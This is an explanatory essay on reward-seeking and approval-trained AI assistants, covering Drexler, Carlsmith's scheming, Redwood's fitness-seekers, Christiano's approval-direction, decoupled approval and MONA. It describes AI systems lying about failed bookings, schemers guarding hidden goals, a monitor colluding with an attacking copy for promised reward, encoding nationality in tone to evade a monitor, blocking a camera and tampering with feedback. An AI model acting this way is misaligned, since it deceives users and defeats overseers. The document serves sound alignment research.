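Drexler rejects the objection that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward, because he thinks it confuses the developers, the training system and the trained agent. The training system runs the agent, records what happens and uses reward as information for adjusting the agent. In DeepMind's work on agents that play many Atari games, for example, scores from different games had no common scale. The researchers had to keep adjusting the scores during training to make them useful as learning signals, and could not simply add them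 up as amounts of something the agent valued. Training also pools experience from many copies of an agent, including exploratory actions that lower the reward of the copy that takes them.

This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seeking, or choosing behaviour according to what the system believes its grader rewards. A particular assistant may still have learned to do it. Drexler also warns that reinforcement learning can drive harmful behaviour on a large scale. For example, a system with internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from the fall in prices.

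Drexler's case for bounded goals rests on a limit to instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. He points out that the thesis applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with one sentence to translate gains nothing from still existing next year, and any effort it put into surviving would be waste that developers can train away. The task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

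Drexler's discussion of advice comes closest to the problem of approval. Let $V(a)$ be the value of the result if a client follows advice $a$, $p(a)$ the probability that she follows it, and $V_0$ the value of the result if she does not. An adviser that optimises for results maximises

$$p(a)\,V(a) + \big(1-p(a)\big)\,V_0$$

and can raise this by making its advice more persuasive. Suppose honest advice is worth 10 if she follows it and has a 50% chance of convincing her, exaggerated advice is worth 6 and has a 90% chance, and $V_0$ is 0. The honest advice scores 5 and the exaggerated advice 5.4. Drexler proposes optimising for the result on condition that the client accepts the advice, which is $V(a)$ alone. The honest advice then wins by 10 to 6, and persuasion adds nothing to the score.

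Training on ratings of the advice would bring the incentive back, because clients often rate a message before acting on it, whatever its $V(a)$. If commercial developers compete and measure success by demand for their systems' output, Drexler expects that "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". His own argument therefore allows a service with a strictly bounded task to be seductive.

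### What language models changed

Drexler returned to his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture fitted current AI quite well, although he had not anticipated language models. He had imagined many specialised systems, but developers could adapt one general model to many distinct services. He thought predictive models of approval already existed, since a system that tries to serve people can consult a language model and learn that people would reject happiness through forced brain surgery. He also saw RLHF as support for his view of reward. He argued that RLHF adjusts a model's parameters, and that language models don't look for easier text to write to get more reward.

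Other revisions weakened Drexler's case. A language model can play an AI system with a bounded task or one that plans to conquer the world, depending on the prompt. The argument that bounded goals make such plans pointless gives little reassurance about a model imitating a character with different goals. Drexler also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even with AI services available.

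Two of his 2023 judgements now look weaker. He wrote that the scenarios of manipulative advice he discussed had not yet occurred, but two years later OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. His judgement about reward also looks weaker, because *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points to signs of motives resembling reward-seeking in some current models.

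### Whether services stay bounded

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the report in 2019, arguing that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that competes with a single general agent. He accepted that developers could train many services to be short-sighted. He was less sure about a service that coordinates the others, because it would need a broad understanding of the world and perhaps arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. He also argued that some tasks are hard to divide. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how several services would share that work.

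Rohin Shah replied that a task can be bounded and still involve broad understanding, as translation does. He expected the coordinator itself to consist of bounded services. He and Ngo agreed that much of their dispute depended on how well complex tasks divide into parts.

Ngo then asked whether a service would seize extra resources if it discovered that they would help it achieve its bounded goal. Shah said it would, but by a bound he meant a time limit, and he hoped no system could both seize large resources and use them within that time. The protection therefore depends on what a system can do before its time runs out. A limit of one conversation restricts an assistant that only writes text far more than one that can spend money and run software.

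They also disagreed about how long people would keep the final say. Ngo expected competition to push people out of decisions, starting with company executives who could no longer improve on an AI system's advice. Shah expected people to keep approving important decisions for a long time, much as drivers follow Google Maps but check that the road isn't closed. Ngo replied that this would make the AI system the chief executive and the people its board of directors. In either arrangement, human approval would be one of the last checks on a plan, and Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about training on approval would apply to that check.

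### What an objective is about and how far it extends

Ngo and Shah were arguing about how far a service's goal extends. The argument that approval-trained assistants have world-directed goals is about the subject of the goal. The two can vary independently, so a goal can also concern only the task and still have no end. The booking assistant could have any of these four:

| | The end of the conversation settles it | It remains open after the conversation |
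|---|---|---|
| **It concerns the task's inputs and outputs** | Report exactly what the booking tool returned | Keep every report true to the tool's results for as long as the service runs |
| **It concerns a person's state of mind** | Leave the traveller content when she rates the chat | Keep the traveller content with the assistant for years |

An assistant that aims only to report this one booking accurately gains nothing by lying or by acting after the chat. If it aims to keep all future reports accurate, it still has no direct reason to lie about the ticket, but it would gain by preventing anyone from replacing it with a less accurate version. Both goals concern accurate reporting, which is harmless, but the second is open-ended, and that creates a motive for self-preservation.

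An assistant that aims for the traveller to be content when she rates the chat would tell her that a failed booking had gone through, but it would have no reason to influence her afterward. If it wants her to be content for years, it may well tell the truth about the ticket, because she would otherwise find out at the airport. But it also has reason to lower her expectations, learn her weak points and keep her from trying another service. Restricting what the approval is about removes the reason to deceive, but removing the reason to gather lasting influence takes a separate limit on how far the approval extends.

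The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "training-gaming" for a system that understands how it is trained and deliberately aims to do well in training. He compares it to an engineer who makes widgets with an eye to his performance reviews, either because he likes good reviews or because he wants a raise. Training-gaming is terminal if the system values doing well on the episode for its own sake, and instrumental if doing well serves some further goal. In the most common story about the instrumental kind, the system wants power later, and Carlsmith calls systems with that motive schemers. An assistant that values only the rating at the end of a chat would be a terminal training-gamer.

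A terminal training-gamer can still mislead people about itself. Carlsmith borrows an example in which someone asks an AI system whether it wants to help humans. The system could warmly assure them that it exists to help, or admit at length that it has many wants, some of them no help to anyone, and that it can't fully explain them. Raters would plausibly prefer the assurance even if the admission were true. A system with no interest in ratings would face the same pressure, since training penalises the honest reply whatever the system's motive.

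### Reward on the episode, return on the action, influence on deployment

Systems that seek reward can differ in how far their goals extend. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seekers" to mean systems that aim to do well in the process that selects them, and describes three idealised kinds.

A reward-on-the-episode seeker chooses actions that lead to high reward in the current episode. After a booking error, it still confirms the booking if it expects that to earn a better rating. Its goal need not be the exact number the training program uses, since Redwood also counts goals very close to it, such as the score a reward model would assign. Redwood also lists a messier variant that fits approval training well. This assistant thinks of itself as following instructions as users intend them, but it has learned to treat whatever earns reward as what users want.

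A return-on-the-action seeker has a narrower goal. In basic reinforcement learning, training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the booking assistant searches, pays, reports, and then receives a single rating of 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$, every step has a return of 0.9, so a system that seeks return on each action behaves the same way as one that seeks reward on the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are about 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9, and the system still gets the highest return at each step by raising the final rating.

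The two goals favor different actions when training reinforces steps by different criteria, for instance when a developer adds a separate approval score to each action. This can also happen unintentionally, because many training methods limit how strongly a single action can affect an update. Redwood suggests that a return-on-the-action seeker might be safer, since it is nearly impossible to take over anything important with one action. Redwood finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the model could still cooperate across its separate actions. Once one action gained control of the reward, the model could reward the earlier ones while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight regard for them might be enough.

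A deployment influence-seeker aims to be the system that developers choose to deploy, and it will give up reward to get there. If the developers compare versions only by travellers' ratings, such a booking assistant lies about the ticket. If they also check confirmations against the tool's logs and reject versions that made false ones, it tells the truth for as long as it expects the checks to continue.

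Redwood proposes "honest tests" that could tell some of these systems apart. Developers would truthfully offer a system full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept even though developers will then decline to deploy it, because deployment doesn't matter to its goal. An influence-seeker should refuse, to stay undetected. The test works only if the system believes the offer, which it may not, especially after developers have trained against earlier failures.

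The kind of motive a system has therefore affects what happens after developers find a problem. If they notice reward-seeking and keep training until the signs disappear, they may have produced a system that seeks influence or hides its reward-seeking better. Redwood thinks developers could avoid this by not training too closely against their own tests. It also expects competition to tempt them to train against the tests anyway, since the alternatives are to deploy a visibly misaligned system or to fall behind. These cases are idealised, and Redwood expects real systems to have a mix of motives without clear boundaries between them.

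### How long an episode lasts

A bounded goal gives less protection the more the system can do within the bound. Consider a system that seeks reward only in the current episode. Taking control away from people could be its best way to get reward only if the episode allows enough actions to do it, or if the system can cooperate across episodes. Redwood Research considers it unlikely that a system could take control within an episode that ends when it has built a single training environment. A takeover is much more plausible if the system treats its whole deployment as one long episode.

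Redwood defines an episode by its shared reward, so an episode need not match a conversation. If developers train an assistant to write an answer and then reward it separately for checking the answer, one transcript contains two episodes. If they give one reward for work spread over many transcripts, all of that work is a single episode. *Scheming AIs* instead defines an episode by time, as the period beyond which training does not penalise a system for ignoring what happens.

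These definitions agree for InstructGPT's single answers but differ when the reward depends on something the user does later. Meta's character team tried a signal that recorded whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. If such a signal trained single messages directly, each message would be an episode under the first definition, but under the second the episode would last up to ten minutes longer. With a signal based on whether the user is still active in the second week, the second definition would extend the episode to two weeks, even if the assistant had written only one message.

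The choice of approval signal therefore sets the length of the episode. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Ratings given later catch more false confirmations, but if the company turned long-term satisfaction directly into a reward, the assistant would be rewarded for whatever kept users satisfied over that period. That could include good service, lower expectations or dependence on the product.

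The system's own estimate of its episode may also be wrong. Once an assistant is deployed, there may be no reward on the current episode. Redwood thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would then do. It might act as though it were still in training, however strong the evidence against this, because a system that always assumes a grader is present never loses reward in training by slacking off. Or it might give its other motives more weight as it becomes more confident that nobody will use the conversation for training.

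### Learning from live users

Training often continues after release. *Scheming AIs* assumes that developers will keep sampling a deployed system's conversations with users, assigning rewards to them and updating the system. Cursor already does something close to this with Composer, sometimes several times a day. The same people then use successive versions of the assistant, so one version's effect on its users can change the ratings a later version receives.

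In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system exploits changes that it causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender alters its readers' interests. They call such changes auto-induced distributional shift. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. An incentive that is present is revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. For example, a recommender that looks only at the next click may gain from making its readers more predictable without learning to do it.

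They tested this with two simple problems. One asks a learner to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other at the next step. That guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later, so only a learner that takes later errors into account has reason to make it. In the other problem, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, and cooperating now helps only its future self. The researchers set the agent to value only immediate reward, which should make it defect every time.

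Ordinary learning methods mostly behaved as intended. Failures became common when the team added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to their settings. Each learner still optimised only its immediate performance, but the selection step compared results over a longer interval, so it favoured learners that had made their own future easier. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also sometimes failed even though it was set to optimise only immediate performance.

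In a simulation of news recommendation, population-based training caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. Rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, fixed the simple problems but didn't work well in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into that simulation, so it can't show how large the effect would be with real readers. It does show that changing how developers select learners can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same.

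Developers of AI assistants run a selection step of this kind. Meta, for example, compared versions of its chat models in live tests. If a team trains each version to please users on single messages, but keeps the version with the best engagement over several weeks, selection favours whatever produced that engagement, which could be better answers or changes in the users. Choosing once among a few versions exerts much less pressure than the thousands of updates in a training run, but the pressure accumulates over years of releases.

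Frequent retraining on single messages, by contrast, gives an answer no credit for its effect on later ratings. If last week's answers lowered a traveller's expectations, she rates this week's answers higher, and training reinforces only this week's. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to change her is present but probably hidden, and a reward signal or selection step that covers a longer period could reveal it.

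A system can still influence users when the incentive to do so is hidden from it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that even short-sighted recommenders can cause systematic, undesirable shifts in users' preferences. It proposes estimating the shifts a system would cause before releasing it, and defining in advance which ones are unwanted. Developers would still need to do this for an assistant with a bounded goal.

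### Promises of reward from elsewhere

A system that seeks reward only for its actions in one episode may still respond to what it expects to happen long after that episode. Reward is a record that training uses, so a developer can store a transcript today and assign its reward next year. If the system values that reward whenever it arrives, anyone who might supply it later can influence the system now.

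Redwood Research considers a case in which a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, and the watched copy is planning an attack. A monitor that seeks reward on its own episode would normally report the attack, since reporting earns reward and the other copy's success does not. But the watched copy could promise to reward the monitor for its silence after taking over. Giving that reward would take very little effort for a system that controlled the training process, so the monitor might expect it even without an offer. Redwood also mentions the more speculative possibility that a short-sighted system believes it is in a simulation that a future AI system runs to reward help with a takeover.

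*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the general difficulty that a system might have reasons to act for the long term even if it places no value on future rewards. These reasons could come from anthropic uncertainty or acausal trade. Anthropic uncertainty is doubt about which of several possible situations one is in, such as the real world or a simulation. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate but can predict each other's behaviour well enough to act on those predictions.

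These promises matter more if reward has no ceiling. Suppose the monitor gets a reward of 1 for reporting the attack and thinks there is a 1% chance of a later reward of 1,000 for silence. Silence has an expected reward of 10, so the monitor stays silent. If it values any reward above 1 the same as a reward of 1, the promise is worth only 0.01 and it reports the attack. Promises also matter more when ordinary rewards give no guidance, for instance when the attack is so subtle that the developer would never notice whether the monitor reported it.

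Redwood is unsure how worried to be. Monitors may be too short-sighted to respond to distant rewards, and developers could decide not to keep transcripts of the monitors' work, so that nobody could train on them later. A future AI system might still find other ways to reward them. Developers can also make promises, including the promise of an honest test, so a system that distrusts its developers' offers may also distrust a stranger's.

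A goal about the traveller's contentment at the end of the chat is more securely bounded than a goal about her recorded rating, although the two would produce the same false confirmation. Once she has closed the window, nobody can reward the assistant by changing how content she was. Somebody who gains access to the data can still change her rating years later. Even if the assistant seeks only her contentment, a promise of later reward could still appeal to it if it isn't sure whether the chat is real.

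### Goals that outlast the episode

Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce goals limited to the current episode. A system that seeks reward over all its episodes behaves almost the same in training as one that seeks it only in the current episode. Training could distinguish the two if the first system helped other copies of itself or protected a loophole for later use. If episodes never affect one another, the system has few opportunities to do this, so training does little to favor the goal limited to one episode.

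Text about AI may also favour the longer goal. People usually refer to a whole model by one name, such as ChatGPT, and seldom to a single run of it, so a model that learns to pursue "its" reward might include the rewards of every copy. A model can switch easily between the two goals, in either direction, because only its idea of what counts as itself has to change.

When episodes do affect one another, training favours a model that seeks reward only in the current episode. Suppose developers reward a model for reporting honestly whether it cheated in an earlier episode. A model that cares about reward in all its episodes might conceal the cheating so that the developers don't close the loophole, and it would receive less reward for the report. Training on live use could create many such conflicts, for example when several copies of an assistant share a coding project and each receives reward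 for its own part. Continued training could therefore lead an assistant to seek its users' approval over longer periods while caring less about the reward its other copies receive.

A system with long-term goals might respond by hiding them. *Scheming AIs* retells a hypothetical example from 2019 in which developers train a robot to go to place A, but it wants to reach place B in the long run. If it heads for B during training, the updates will change its goal. So it goes to A until training ends and then goes to B as often as it likes. This plan works only if performing well in training protects the robot's goal from modification. Carlsmith calls this the goal-guarding hypothesis and treats it as a question for experiments.

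Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that such plans would last. A schemer scores well only because it reasons that doing so serves its distant goal. Since this reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, the model may lose the part that does it and become a system that simply seeks to score well. But Redwood applies the same idea to influence-seekers, which could be schemers that have lost track of why they wanted to be selected.

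It also gives reasons to doubt that short-term goals would survive much reflection. A system has little reason to preserve a goal such as high reward on this episode, but it does have reason to preserve even a weak long-term goal, so the long-term goal may become more influential over time. Concepts such as reward also become hard to apply once a system has options very different from those it had in training, including control of the reward process itself. An influence-seeker that has secured its deployment has little more to gain in the near term, so a small concern for its later influence could come to determine its behavior.

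## The case for rating actions instead of seeking approval

Even if the booking assistant's goal ends with the conversation, it has a reason to lie, because the traveller's rating depends on what she believes when she gives it. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later helped develop RLHF, described an "approval-directed" agent, which uses a person's approval to choose its actions but doesn't try to obtain that approval. For each action it could take, the agent estimates how its overseer would rate the action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

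### Predicting a judgement and causing one

Let $R$ be the rating that ends up in the records, and let $V(a)$ be the rating the overseer would give to action $a$ on reflection. An assistant that seeks ratings chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a\; E\big[\,R\mid \text{the assistant does } a\,\big]$$

and an approval-directed assistant chooses

$$\arg\max_a\; E\big[\,V(a)\,\big]$$

where $\arg\max_a$ means the action that makes the expression after it largest. In the first rule the action is one of the causes of the rating. In the second it is only the thing the overseer would judge, and carrying it out does nothing to the judgement. Suppose the assistant could open the ratings database and enter a perfect score for itself. That would make $R$ as high as possible. An overseer who thought the proposal over would rate it at or near zero, so the approval-directed assistant leaves the database alone.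 Flattery fails for the same reason. It may put the overseer in a better mood today, but $V(a)$ depends on whether he would call flattering him a good idea after a few hours' thought.

The overseer does not have to actually rate the agent's actions. Christiano's easiest case assumes a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, the agent asks the system what rating, from 0 to 1, the overseer would give if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

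This objective fits poorly into both categories used in the dispute about approval-trained assistants. It refers to a person's judgement, which lies outside the task, but it gives the assistant no reason to change the person, because no such change counts as success. Whether an assistant can have such an objective, and whether training can produce it, are separate questions.

Christiano later grouped approval-direction with two similar designs under the name "act-based agents". One imitates what the user would do, and the other follows the user's short-term preferences about how things are done. All three choose actions by a standard for the actions themselves and leave the user to evaluate the distant future.

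### The booking assistant before an informed judge

The earlier invented numbers had the traveller rate what she saw in the chat, and lying averaged 0.98 against 0.82 for honesty. Now put a judge in her place who has read the booking tool's log. He gives honest reports the same ratings as she did, including 0.1 for an admitted failure, so honesty still averages 0.82. But he rates a false report of success 0. With the tool still failing 20% of the time, the lying assistant now averages

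$$0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 0 = 0.80$$

because the lie has lost the 0.18 it had earned from her false belief.

The margin is thin because this judge rates an admitted failure only slightly higher than a lie, but it is enough to reverse the direction of training. Under the same drift penalty as before, an assistant that starts out lying after 1% of errors would end up lying after about 0.6% with $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.4% with $\beta = 0.1$. With the traveller's ratings, those rates were 36% and 97%. A judge who reflected on how much it matters to hear about a failed booking in time might rate the admission 0.6. Honesty would then have an average rating of 0.92.

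The calculation assumes that the assistant can predict this judge's ratings. If the prediction is based on the judgments of people who saw only the chat, the false report scores 0.9 again.

### Graceful failure and the weaker party

Christiano doesn't claim that an approval-directed agent acts optimally. If it plays chess, it picks the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the agent's decisions can't be better than the weaker of the two can recognise. The agent is still useful because it can be much cheaper and faster than the overseer. Christiano hopes to raise the limit by improving overseer and agent together, with AI systems helping the overseer judge their successors.

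He argues that in return the overseer has a far easier job. The overseer needs to know only what the agent knows to judge an action, whereas judging an outcome may require evaluating a whole future, including worlds that would seem alien to us. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. Long enough reflection might reveal which one, but to guide the agent, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence.

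More knowledge than that can even do harm. In another of his examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that its overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. Ratings that reflect the stakes prevent this. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and a detour, say, 0.995, the agent takes the detour. The booking judge avoids this problem because he knows nothing that the assistant doesn't.

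Christiano argues that approval-direction "fails gracefully" when the specification is slightly wrong. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the mistake from people who would correct it. If an approval-directed agent's overseer is apathetic and rates carelessly, the agent would merely do careless work, and the overseer would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that concealed it. Christiano also thinks a rough model of people is enough to rule out the worst actions, since an agent needs to know very little about people to predict that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent that has orders to shut down but believes it could do more good by continuing will shut down if the overseer would rate shutting down higher.

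This argument is persuasive for errors that lower all the ratings or blur the differences between them. Errors that overrate particular actions are more dangerous. If a predictor is right about a million possible actions but wrongly gives one bizarre action 0.99, an agent that searches all of them for the highest rating will find that one. As the search improves, the rarity of such errors offers less protection.

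### Objections and Christiano's answers

One objection is that this search can select for manipulation even if the agent has no wish to manipulate anybody. Suppose the agent contains a perfect simulation of its overseer and shows it a detailed description of every possible plan. One of those descriptions would brainwash the simulated overseer into approving. Defenders reply that the agent should search over single actions, which are a smaller space than whole sequences, and that the overseer should be more capable than the process that proposes the actions. They concede that even a weak process, if it searches for long enough, will reach proposals that the overseer misjudges.

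Christiano's remedy is to make the agent approval-directed on the inside as well. It would perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it, rather than because the result helps predict which action he would rate highest. An agent that only maximises predicted approval may come across the overseer's mistakes and exploit them, but an internally approval-directed agent wouldn't look for them, because he wouldn't approve of looking. This seems to require a judgement about every step, and then about every step of making that judgement. Christiano answers that goal-directed systems have the same regress and stop it in the same way, with simple rules and heuristics that run without further thought. Critics doubt that the remedy avoids errors in the overseer's ratings rather than moving them from actions to steps of reasoning, and it does depend on his judging steps of reasoning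 better than he judges results.

A harder problem arises when the agent learns what approval is from examples. Suppose the overseer sometimes enters a rating for a past action, and the agent learns to predict these ratings. Christiano accepts that a clever enough agent will work out that "approval" means whatever rating the overseer later enters. He maintains that it still won't try to manipulate the rating, since it only selects the action with the highest predicted rating. But he adds that the prediction depends on the agent's predictions about itself, because what the overseer enters later depends on what the agent does now. In the booking case, this dependence removes much of the benefit, because the agent is predicting an actual rating instead of a hypothetical judgement. The false confirmation creates the belief that leads the overseer to enter 0.9, so an accurate predictor predicts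 0.9. Christiano wrote that he would not want to use this version where the stakes were high.

He also worried at first that black-box search would give developers only crude control over whether the resulting system was approval-directed. In such a search, developers try many candidate systems and keep those that behave well, with little insight into how they work. He later withdrew this conclusion and wrote that powerful search or gradient descent, the method that trains today's language models, could probably produce approval-directed agents. Making that work, or understanding what prevents it, became his main priority.

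Reflection may go wrong, because a person who thinks for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers a modest standard, such as what the overseer would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Developers still have to specify which person and what kind of reflection, and Christiano regards both as unsolved problems that goal-directed designs also face.

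### Decoupling the rated action from the action taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind turned part of the idea into a training algorithm in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They asked how an agent can learn a task when it can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. One of their examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is, and learns to change his preferences to make him easier to satisfy.

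In their setting, the overseer's approval of an action already takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent can maximise approval one step at a time. The trouble is that the action may change the rating on its way to the agent. Their solution, decoupled approval, rates a different action from the one the agent carries out. At each step:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, an action $a$ and a query $k$.
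2. It carries out $a$.
3. The overseer rates $k$, and the agent receives this rating with whatever distortion $a$ has caused.
4. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rating received.

Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between working, which the overseer rates 1, and tampering, which he rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, working is rated 1 and tampering gets a rating of 10. With decoupling, tampering raises the average rating of both actions equally. A query about working receives $1 + 0.5\times 10 = 6$ on average and a query about tampering receives $0 + 0.5\times 10 = 5$, which preserves the overseer's preference for working.

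The proof generalises this. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's true rating of $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ the distortion. The average update is then proportional to

$$E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + E[c]\;E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $k$ more likely. The split is possible because the agent chose $a$, and with it the distortion, independently of $k$. The last factor always averages zero, so the distortion drops out.

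This was tested in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the feedback is a physical object. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the rating, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the rating received differed from the true one by more than 10.

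| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
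| Reward through a channel the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the better decoupled agent tampered no more often than one with no motive to. Approval of the action taken was enough to remove most of the tampering. Those agents no longer went out of their way to reach the blocks, but threw a block if they passed one while collecting apples. Penalties can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector had missed no tampering by an agent it wasn't training, but an agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and got past it in 46% of episodes.

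The approval in these tests came from a network that had learned the task with a secure reward, not from people. Such a network is close to an ideal overseer.

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to influence the rating only if an action distorts the ratings of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They call the exceptions "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Persuasion often has this effect. For example, an assistant that talks its user into enjoying flattery raises the user's rating of flattery in particular. If tampering in the example adds 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries receive an average rating of $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent tampers. Once $p$ passes 10%, this average exceeds the rating of 1 for working, and training then increases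 $p$. Below 10%, training still favors working, and the researchers suggest that decoupling may remain effective if such actions are rare enough.

Rating actions also doesn't give raters information they lack. A traveller who rates the action "tell her the flight is booked" without seeing the tool's log would still approve of it, even if the booking had failed.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

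A later method from Google DeepMind, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval or MONA, drops the two separate actions and concentrates on the time horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose senior author is Rohin Shah, aim it at multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its return, which includes all later rewards, while MONA credits the action $a_i$, taken in state $s_i$, with

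$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

Suppose the booking assistant can make a later false confirmation more believable by telling the traveller early on that confirmation numbers often take days to arrive. An overseer rates that remark 0.40 and a plain answer 0.45. The false confirmation earns 1 after the remark and 0.9 after the plain answer. Ordinary training adds the later reward to each rating, and it reinforces the remark because $0.40 + 1 = 1.40$ is more than $0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35$. MONA uses only the ratings, 0.40 and 0.45, so it doesn't reinforce the remark. But MONA still reinforces the false confirmation itself when the booking fails, because the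 false confirmation earns 0.9 and an honest report earns 0.1 within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorem uses the same control incentives as the earlier analysis of the traveller's belief. It shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a rater think that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore removes the incentive to groom a rater over several steps, but not the incentive to mislead her in a single step. They write that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in single answers, so other methods have to address it.

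The researchers tested MONA in three environments, two of them with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass, and its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on the observed reward but better on the separate tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

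In the other language-model environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided the case from its own rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The environment was designed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant more favourably than an English one, and its decision followed the tone. The monitor detected almost none of this. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

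The third environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera watching the hole and push in two boxes. A fully short-sighted agent didn't learn to do this, but agents became more likely to learn it as they optimised over more steps.

### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at $r^A$. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewrite with the reward a frozen copy of the model earned by making the loan decision. The hidden code returned, because rewrites that conveyed nationality through their tone led the frozen model to decisions that earned more reward. The training was as short-sighted as before, and the only change was that approval now depended on an outcome.

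The MONA paper orders the ways an overseer can rate actions by how much the ratings depend on the actions' results. The safest is for the overseer to predict how he would finish the task himself and approve actions that would help him. This also rules out good plans that he couldn't carry out, so the paper uses a looser form, in which he predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. He could leave the prediction to a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice a loan applicant's nationality hidden in the agent's text, expect it to raise the reward, and bid accordingly without mentioning it. If he finishes the task in a simulator and reports his score, the agent gains by influencing how he finishes it. If he waits for the real result and rates the action by that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

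Christiano's $V(a)$ belongs near the safe end, since it depends on what an overseer would think of an action, not on what happens afterwards. A reward model trained on people's comparisons is a learned substitute for the overseer's judgment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned substitutes in the grid environment. In the data released with the original work, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with exact approval never cheated and did the intended thing in 99.9%. Heath trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended thing in only 11.9% of episodes.

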